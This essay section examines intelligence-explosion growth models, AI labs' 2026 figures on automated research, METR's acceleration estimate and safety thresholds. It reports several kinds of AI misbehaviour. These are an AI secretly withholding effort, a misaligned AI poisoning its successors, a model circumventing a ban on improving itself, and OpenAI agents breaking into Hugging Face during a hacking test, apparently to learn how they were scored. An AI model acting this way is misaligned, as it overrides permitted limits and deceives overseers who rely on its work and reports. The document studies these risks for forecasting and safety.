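### Estimates of r

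Researchers can estimate r before AI automates anything, by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human research effort has grown. In computer vision, for example, Epoch AI measured research effort by counting the people who published relevant papers, and found that the efficiency of image recognition doubled about every nine months from 2012 to 2022. The table gives the central estimates from Forethought's report.

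| Field | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under fixed limits) | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 (5th to 95th percentile: 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning (data needed for training) | 1.6 |
| Boolean satisfiability (finding out whether a logical formula can be true) | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The last figure comes from comparing a median efficiency gain of 28% a year with growth of about 7% a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees, and Eth and Davidson advise treating it with particular caution. They give most weight to the estimate for computer vision, but even that measures the efficiency of training a system, while their argument depends on the efficiency of running it. Preliminary work at Epoch AI suggested that r was at least as high for language models.

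They then raised the estimate, because these figures leave out improvements made after the main training and most of the gains that let AI do new things. Correcting for either omission might double r, so their best guess became roughly 1 to 4. They then lowered it to roughly 0.5 to 2, because hardware had been growing throughout the period and would not grow in their scenario.

These adjustments are judgments rather than measurements, and the final range includes both the slowing and the accelerating paths in the table of doubling times. Eth and Davidson put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at between 30% and 60% if AI automates AI research, hardware stays constant and people do not intervene. That is a fair reading of evidence that could not yet rule out much, and it is more cautious than Good's claim that an ultraintelligent machine would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence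 explosion.

### Scarce computing power

Researchers need computers to test their ideas. If the number of computers stays the same, a million extra AI researchers may add little because they have to wait for computers to become available. How much this matters depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, usually written σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose labour and computing power matter equally, and labour increases a hundredfold while computing power stays fixed. In the standard formula, research output rises about thirtyfold if σ is 2, tenfold if σ is 1, not quite twofold if σ is 0.5, and not at all if σ is zero.

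*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) was the first attempt to estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power, for leading AI research. In its baseline model, the two are strong substitutes, so automated researchers could keep accelerating progress on a fixed stock of computers. In an alternative model, which accounts for the growing demands of experiments at the scale of the best systems, σ is close to zero and extra labour achieves very little.

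The two models give opposite answers because they count computing power differently. If a company acquires ten times as much computing power, but its best system also needs ten times as much to train, the company can run no more full-scale experiments than before. Whether its researchers have gained anything depends on how much they can learn from small experiments. Whitfill and Wu had limited data on computing power and wages, and in a later paper with Cunningham they call the findings inconclusive.

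Forethought's report suggests several ways around the shortage of computing power. More efficient algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so the same computers can run more experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models that used less than a thousandth of its computing power. Automated researchers could also find bugs before running an experiment, stop it as soon as the result was clear, or concentrate on kinds of improvement that need little computing power. These methods work well if small experiments are informative. If only experiments near full scale are informative, each useful experiment will need more computing power as AI systems improve, and making small experiments more efficient will not help.

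A related objection is that much algorithmic progress may work only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues, drawing on work by Hans Gundlach and others, illustrate this with an extreme formula:

C = min(A, T) · T

C is the AI's capability, A the quality of its algorithms and T its training compute. If T stays at 10, improving A from 1 to 10 raises C from 10 to 100, but improving it from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing. Automated researchers could find many excellent algorithms that would help only on computers larger than any that exist. However, researchers may have favoured large-scale algorithms because they expected their computers to keep growing. With fixed hardware, they would have more reason to look for other kinds.

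Training time could also slow progress, since the best systems take months to train, and Ord proved that growth can't become infinite by any fixed date if every round takes some minimum time. Eth and Davidson reply that rounds can get shorter if developers use part of each efficiency gain to train faster. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes 90% as long as the one before, any number of runs will take less than 20 months in total. If each takes 75% as long, the limit is eight months. Gains used for speed can't also make the system more capable, so this requires r to be comfortably above 1. Davidson separately estimated that retraining would make the passage from automated research to superhuman AI up to about three times as long.

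### Thorstad's doubts about sustained growth

David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* disputes the assumption that rapid growth would continue long enough to produce an explosion. He argues that good ideas become harder to find, that any process with many parts is eventually limited by the part that nobody has improved, and that hardware faces physical limits. He also points out that exponential increases in computing power have often brought only linear gains in performance, as in chess. He thinks the claim of an explosion is extraordinary and so needs much stronger evidence than its defenders have supplied.

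Ideas do get harder to find, but this does not imply that r is below 1. Computer chips are the standard example of a field that has needed ever more researchers to keep up its pace. Yet Davidson estimated that r for computing hardware had historically been about 7, because the price of computing power halved about seven times for each doubling of total research spending. The estimate may be too high, since manufacturing experience and economies of scale also lowered prices. Despite these large returns, hardware progress did not explode, because better chips did not by themselves supply the industry with more engineers.

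The chess example is weaker than it seems because whether progress looks linear depends on the scale, as Ord's own example showed. The feedback depends on how much a more capable AI would add to research, which neither chess ratings nor the odds of winning measure.

The objection about bottlenecks is harder to answer. If AI makes nine-tenths of research a thousand times faster and leaves the remaining tenth unchanged, the whole process becomes slightly less than ten times as fast. Forethought's report notes that people could move to the work AI cannot do, so automating 95% of tasks would put twenty times as much human effort into the rest. This gain is considerable but happens only once. Further acceleration requires AI to take over the remaining tasks too, which the report's scenario assumes it has done.

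In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an AI agent that helps improve an algorithm with a robot that helps pick apples. The robot clears the low branches, and people still have to pick the rest. A second robot with the same reach would find nothing left to pick, however cheap it was. Many improvements by AI in its first months could therefore be a poor guide to later months. The comparison concerns agents with a fixed reach, though, and a taller robot would find more apples. An explosion would require each round of improvements to produce an agent with sufficiently greater reach.

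Physical limits must eventually end the process, and Eth and Davidson agree that r would then fall to zero, but they doubt that the limits lie just above human ability. By their estimate, a human brain performs about 10²⁴ operations between birth and productive adulthood, while developers in 2025 were using close to 10²⁶ to train their largest systems. Matching the efficiency of human learning would therefore allow about a hundredfold improvement, or between six and seven doublings. This comparison is a reason to expect room for improvement, but the brain estimate is uncertain, and the comparison doesn't show whether engineers can find the methods or how hard that would be.

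### The 15 per cent threshold

In the September 2026 version of their paper, Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback is already strong enough to accelerate AI progress. The nine authors, mostly economists, avoid "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because people use it for anything from slight feedback to full automation. They define *self-sustaining acceleration* as acceleration in AI capabilities without any growth in outside inputs, such as human labour and training compute. A company could automate all its research without reaching self-sustaining acceleration if returns were poor, or reach it while people still did part of the work.

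In their baseline model, better algorithms affect later progress in two ways. They usually make the next improvement harder to find, and they make AI systems more capable, so that those systems contribute more to research. The strength of each link is an *elasticity*, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it. If 1% better algorithms make AI 0.5% more capable, and 1% more capable AI speeds up research by 0.8%, the loop has a strength of 0.4. Progress accelerates by itself when the strengths of the separate loops add up to more than 1. The total corresponds to p in the growth formula.

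To use real data, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition as follows:

(return to research) × (extra research effort from better AI) × (extra capability from better algorithms) > 1

The model's return to research is very close to Forethought's r. It is set at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and the main research inputs, counting computers as well as people, had both been tripling each year. The model measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines results on many tests. Past data suggest that a doubling of algorithmic efficiency raises the index by about 4.5 points.

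With a return of 1, progress can sustain its pace if each doubling of efficiency also doubles research effort. A doubling of efficiency corresponds to 4.5 points on the index, so each additional point has to raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the AI company Anthropic, scores one point higher than its predecessor, Opus 4.7. Under this takeoff model, Anthropic would have met the threshold if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had made its research about 15% more productive.

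Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made programmers faster. If AI multiplied research productivity by four over that period, as Anthropic's engineers estimated of their own work, the gain was about 9% a point. A gain of 15% a point would have multiplied productivity more than ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They conclude that AI progress was not yet accelerating by itself, but that the feedback seemed to be getting stronger.

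This conclusion is sensitive to the return to research, which they know only roughly.

| Return to research | Gain in research effort needed for each index point |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 31% |
| 1 | about 15% |
| 2 | about 8% |

With a return of 2, the estimated 9% would already reach the threshold. With a return of 1 and only a twofold gain in productivity, the estimate would be about 4%, far below it. In a note for METR (2026), an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, two of the authors called the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and wrote that they could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

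The same model also suggests how far automation might have to go. One way to estimate the missing quantity is to multiply the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers by the gain from making each of them more capable. Older data imply that one extra index point is worth about 15% to 30% more copies. On those figures, a company would have to spend between about half and all of its research budget on running AI researchers to meet the condition. The range is wide, and the method assumes that companies divide their spending efficiently, but outsiders could look for this share in company accounts.

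Even if the condition holds for a time, the acceleration may not last. Suppose that a system needs two processes that use the same amount of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Reducing that process's computing use to zero would double overall efficiency, after which progress would stop. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts. They also distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which matter to the wider economy. AI could improve rapidly at optimising code but slowly at less orderly work. This is Chalmers's correlation condition, which economists can now propose ways to measure.

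Other loops could make up for weak software feedback. More capable AI earns more money, which buys more computers and data, which produce more capable AI. Solomonoff's equations contained a version of this loop in 1985. The loop works more slowly than software research because it depends on building chips and data centres. Local opposition can stop construction, and it ended at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures Cunningham and colleagues cite.

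### Why these models need no drive

In all this work, research effort responds to money, computers and ability, and no equation includes a machine's desire to improve itself. Some of the reasons appear in the authors' descriptions of their work.

The two authors writing for METR say they care about self-improvement because they want to forecast capabilities, which is part of assessing AI risk. Such a forecast concerns how fast capabilities will grow, so a motive matters only if it changes that rate. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), another mathematical treatment, models an entire system of AI research and development "rather than an isolated AI agent". The system includes the processes for generating, evaluating, training and deploying successors. The loop can continue with people heavily involved, provided AI contributions pass through these processes efficiently. A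 research organisation already has a reason to start improving its AI, which an isolated agent would still need.

In Forethought's report, the reason to automate research comes from AI companies. Unless it says otherwise, the report assumes that they pursue what they see as their short-term interests and that nobody slows them down. It adds that the steps leading to a software intelligence explosion "would all be human choices". Cunningham and colleagues take the choice to automate as given and leave it for future work, in which they would model how laboratories decide which research tasks to hand over. Such a model would explain changes in u, the share of machine effort that goes into improvement in the growth formula, in terms of the laboratory's costs and profits.

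The other likely reasons are inferences from the history. Researchers can study growth rates by counting papers, employees and chips and comparing the counts with test results. They have no comparable record of how strongly an AI wishes to improve itself, and including that in a model would add another unknown. Yudkowsky had asked in 2013 for curves of returns that people could check against facts, and economists had the tools to draw them.

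Doubts about the goals of existing systems probably mattered as well. Omohundro's argument applies to agents with persistent goals, and researchers disagree about whether language models have such goals. Forecasters can use a growth model without first settling that dispute, as the drive reading would require, because an AI system that only carries out instructions still adds to research effort.

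Meanwhile, arguments about what an AI would want came to centre on power. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which he first circulated in 2021, has six premises, each conditional on the ones before it. By 2070:

1. It will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make and carry out plans, and understand how power works in the world.
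2. People will have strong incentives to build and use them.
3. It will be much harder to build such systems so that they do not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use.
4. Some of these systems will seek power in ways that cause great damage.
5. This will grow until humanity has permanently lost nearly all its power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

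Carlsmith multiplied his probabilities for the six premises and got about 5%, which he later raised to more than 10%. None of the premises mentions self-improvement. The third is the first to involve the AI's motives, after people have built it for their own reasons, and those motives concern control over the world rather than the AI's own design. An AI that never improved itself could satisfy all six premises if people made it capable enough.

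Self-improvement had thus become separate from the other convergent goals. Researchers could argue that AI was dangerous from resource acquisition and self-preservation alone, without assuming an intelligence explosion, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares had found resources far easier to treat mathematically than greater intelligence. Growth modellers could study self-improvement without reference to goals. No one appears to have planned this division of labour, and the argument about growth rates had never stopped. After 2017, AI research became large enough to supply data, and AI systems became useful enough to take part in the research.

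These models leave out motives and assume that automated researchers apply their ability to the work they receive. An AI that secretly withheld effort, as Salib imagines, would appear in the data as a low return to research or a persistent bottleneck. An AI that pursued its own ends while designing its successor might not appear in the data at all. Eth and Davidson recognise this danger and propose that companies adopt safeguards against misaligned AI "poisoning" the development of later systems before letting AI research accelerate beyond an agreed rate.

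## What AI laboratories measure, and who directs the work

Outsiders can count papers, chips and employees, but the feedback in these growth models happens inside AI companies. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published figures on how much of their research AI systems do. The companies collected most of these figures themselves and chose which to release. According to *When AI Builds AI*, a report from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, public evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" and is not enough to forecast where the automation will lead.

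### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that as of May, the company's AI model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because the number of lines doesn't measure their quality.

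Staff estimates are also hard to interpret. In a March poll of 130 research employees, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with the newest model as without any AI. By October, staff who used the best internal model put the gain at around 12 times, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the October answers very weak evidence, because people gave them with little effort and speeding up one employee does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size and framing.

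Anthropic also tests its models directly.

| Test | Earlier result | Later result | Basis for the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on open-ended coding problems | 26% (late 2025) | 76% (May 2026) | Claude's judgment |
| Speeding up code that trains a small model | about 3 times (May 2025) | about 52 times (April 2026) | Timing, with fixed correctness checks |
| Suggesting a better next step than the researcher took | 51% (November 2025) | 64% (April 2026) | Judgment of a Claude that saw how the session ended |

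In the second test, a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code four times faster. The possible gain depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, so the 52-fold result does not mean Anthropic can train its real models 52 times faster.

The third test comes closer to measuring research judgment. Anthropic picked 129 moments in real work sessions when a researcher had gone off course, showed models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. The models could often improve on the researcher's decision. But in a separate set of 127 moments, where the researcher's next move was already strong, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. The first result therefore doesn't show that models are better than researchers at choosing a direction.

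Anthropic also gave a team of agents the open research problem of whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

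In September Anthropic introduced a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. The levels resemble the stages Yudkowsky had expected in the development of a seed AI.

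Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Anthropic based the ratings on Slack messages and other internal records. It acknowledges that the field has no standard method for such measurements and that using AI systems to rate AI's work is risky, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The word "leads" also overstates Claude's role, since a person still sets the task.

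### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern", its term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers.

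eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, and not how many researchers they could replace. Eight hours that an agent spends on a bad idea count as much as eight hours on a good one.

Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning. Researchers who ran experiments were each running more than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, but the company's computing power had also grown significantly, so the agents may not account for all of the increase.

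### Why a larger share is not the same as stronger feedback

Most of these figures measure how much of the work machines do, not p, the returns to improvement in the growth formula. A company can automate more research because its models have improved, it has bought more computers, or its staff have learned to delegate. While the automated share is rising, progress may speed up even if each improvement doesn't make the next one easier.

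The table shows three imaginary laboratories that automate their research at the same rate. The last three columns give their yearly progress in points on a test.

| Year | Share of research done by AI | No further feedback | Strong feedback | Ideas get much harder to find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| 2 | 60% | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 3 | 100% | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 4 | 100% | 30 | 45 | 20 |
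| 5 | 100% | 30 | about 68 | about 13 |

After three years the laboratories have identical records. The automated share cannot rise above 100%, so the gain from automating more work must end, and the strength of the feedback becomes obvious only then. A company with 26% of its research at AL4 still corresponds to the early years of this table.

Automation can also move the delay to another step. At Anthropic, Claude produced so much code that human review became a new bottleneck. Tom's Hardware pointed out that the company's June publication did not separate the effect of AI's contributions from the effects of human research and of more computing power and data.

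### METR's estimate of the acceleration

METR tried to separate these causes later in the year. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, interviewing employees and studying internal data, including results for unreleased models. METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November.

METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, it judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it by October.

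The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress in research as a whole. Progress in the comparison period may also have been unusually slow. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that other reasonable analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers.

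Outsiders cannot check the 80% estimate properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster.

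In September, Anthropic had reported in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model's tests and risks, that it found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress attributable to AI. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the card's estimate as a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. METR's estimate of 1.9 can be higher without contradicting this because it is later and covers acceleration from every cause. If AI was responsible for 80% of the extra speed, it would by itself have made progress about 1.7 times as fast, still short of a doubling. The same calculation gives about 2.4 at the top of METR's confidence interval.

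METR's estimate is the best public evidence that AI is speeding up its own development. It supports the feedback reading in a basic sense, since better models seem to have helped people produce better models sooner. It doesn't show that the acceleration will continue without more outside inputs, because a single doubling of speed could happen in any of the three imaginary laboratories. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would stop further progress within 12 months, but its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the work, and it was not confident in that conclusion.

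### Naam's objection

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam calculated in September that the self-improvement loop would need to be about five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. If a loop needs a strength of 1 to sustain itself, this one has a strength of about 0.1 to 0.2, and each improvement would lead to further improvements totaling about 11% to 25% of the original.

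noahpinion, in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, summarises Naam's reasons. OpenAI's data showed AI automating only short pieces of research, each gain in capability should buy less extra speed than the last, and continued acceleration would take exponentially more money and computing power. Naam also saw no sign that AI progress was getting faster. METR's report weakened this last point two months later, at least for Anthropic, partly by using models that outsiders could not see.

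Naam's main claim doesn't depend on it, because progress can run at twice its old speed while the loop remains too weak to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues had also concluded that the loop was not yet self-sustaining. But Naam's figure comes from a model with uncertain inputs, and he accepts that he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

Naam's follow-up, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, cites experiments suggesting that more agents can solve many problems faster but add much less when the problems get harder. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August. If Naam is right, doubling that number would help much more with routine experiments than with finding a new idea, though he says the experimental evidence is still limited.

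### Whether a model would start unasked

People started all of this work. Anthropic's engineers gave Claude the code to speed up, its researchers chose the problem for the team of agents, and OpenAI's researchers assigned the tasks they later counted. Success at these tasks is evidence of a model's ability, but it doesn't show whether the model would try to improve itself without being asked.

Even reaching AL5 would not settle whether a system has a drive to improve itself, because the index measures how much supervision the system needs, not why it does the work. At AL5, a system would find a problem, decide what work it required, develop and test a solution, and put it into use without human involvement. It could do all this under a standing instruction to make the next model better.

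There seems to be no good public test of the drive reading, but Omohundro's argument suggests one. Researchers could give a model a long task unrelated to AI, along with a way to improve its own software that would take some time, and not mention improvement in the instructions. They could then vary the length of the task. A system that, like Omohundro's chess robot, improves itself because improvement serves its goal should do so only when enough work remains for the improvement to save more time than it takes. A model that made the improvement regardless of how much work remained might only be copying the habits of human engineers.

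Researchers could also forbid the improvement and see whether the model looked for a way around the ban, as Omohundro expected. A positive result would show only that a model can reason this way during a task that people gave it. It would not show whether the model has lasting goals that would lead it to improve itself outside such a task.

AI agents have gone beyond their instructions. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and concluded in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. This is closer to the behaviour of Eurisko's H59, which took credit for other rules' discoveries, than to self-improvement, because knowing how to get a better score would not have made the agents better at designing AI.

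OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 7 August it further restricted work on its Astra model, because early evidence suggested that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI reports that, in the training work it analysed, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% over the following week. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the reduction.

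People could therefore withdraw work from a model when they chose to, but most of the computing power this freed went straight to other research, because researchers had plenty of other uses for it. The research could continue without any model having a drive to continue it. For someone trying to slow the process down, this reuse of computing power is a more immediate problem than an AI that resists being stopped.

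### Thresholds for self-improvement

Anthropic and OpenAI have set thresholds for when AI's role in research becomes dangerous enough to require stronger safeguards. The table compares those in OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework and the 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

| Threshold | Condition | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Capability |
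| OpenAI, Critical | The model is a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of models in one-fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Capability or rate |
| Anthropic, AI R&D-4 | The model can fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic | Capability |
| Anthropic, AI R&D-5 | The model can cause a year's progress to equal two average years between 2018 and 2024 | Rate |

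For the last threshold, Anthropic measured progress in effective compute, which it estimated had grown about 35-fold a year. Two years of growth in a single year would therefore be roughly a 1,000-fold increase.

None of the four conditions depends on a model's goals. Anthropic's policy addressed goals later, once a model reached AI R&D-4. The company then had to identify the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them. This order is sensible because a company can estimate how much a model contributes to research without knowing its goals, and a model that contributes a great deal could do more damage if its goals are bad.

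Capability thresholds can miss acceleration that begins before they are reached. In its May review of an Anthropic risk report, METR objected that the company's argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating it fully. A threshold based on the rate of progress avoids this problem, but the company has to estimate that rate. In August, Anthropic publicly estimated that AI had already sped up research by a large amount, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company considered it plausible that the true figure was higher.

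METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In November, Ajeya Cotra of METR read METR's findings and the policy Anthropic had rewritten in February as showing that AI had already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish promised a report on where Anthropic stood. Plausible estimates run from 1.3 to 3 and the rule takes effect at 2, so its application depends heavily on the judgment of whoever applies it.

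Public appeals in 2026 also centred on speed. An open letter titled *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July, and in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". He wanted outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, the industry to coordinate on the pace of progress, and governments to cooperate internationally. These proposals concern what companies and governments do, and would make sense whether or not any AI wanted to improve itself.

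Anthropic had set out some of the practical difficulties in June. A meaningful pause would need several leading laboratories in different countries to stop under the same conditions, and each to be able to verify that the others had stopped. They would also need to agree on what would start and end the pause, and who would decide. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and a company that secretly continued could take the lead. Anthropic said it would expect to slow down or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did the same.
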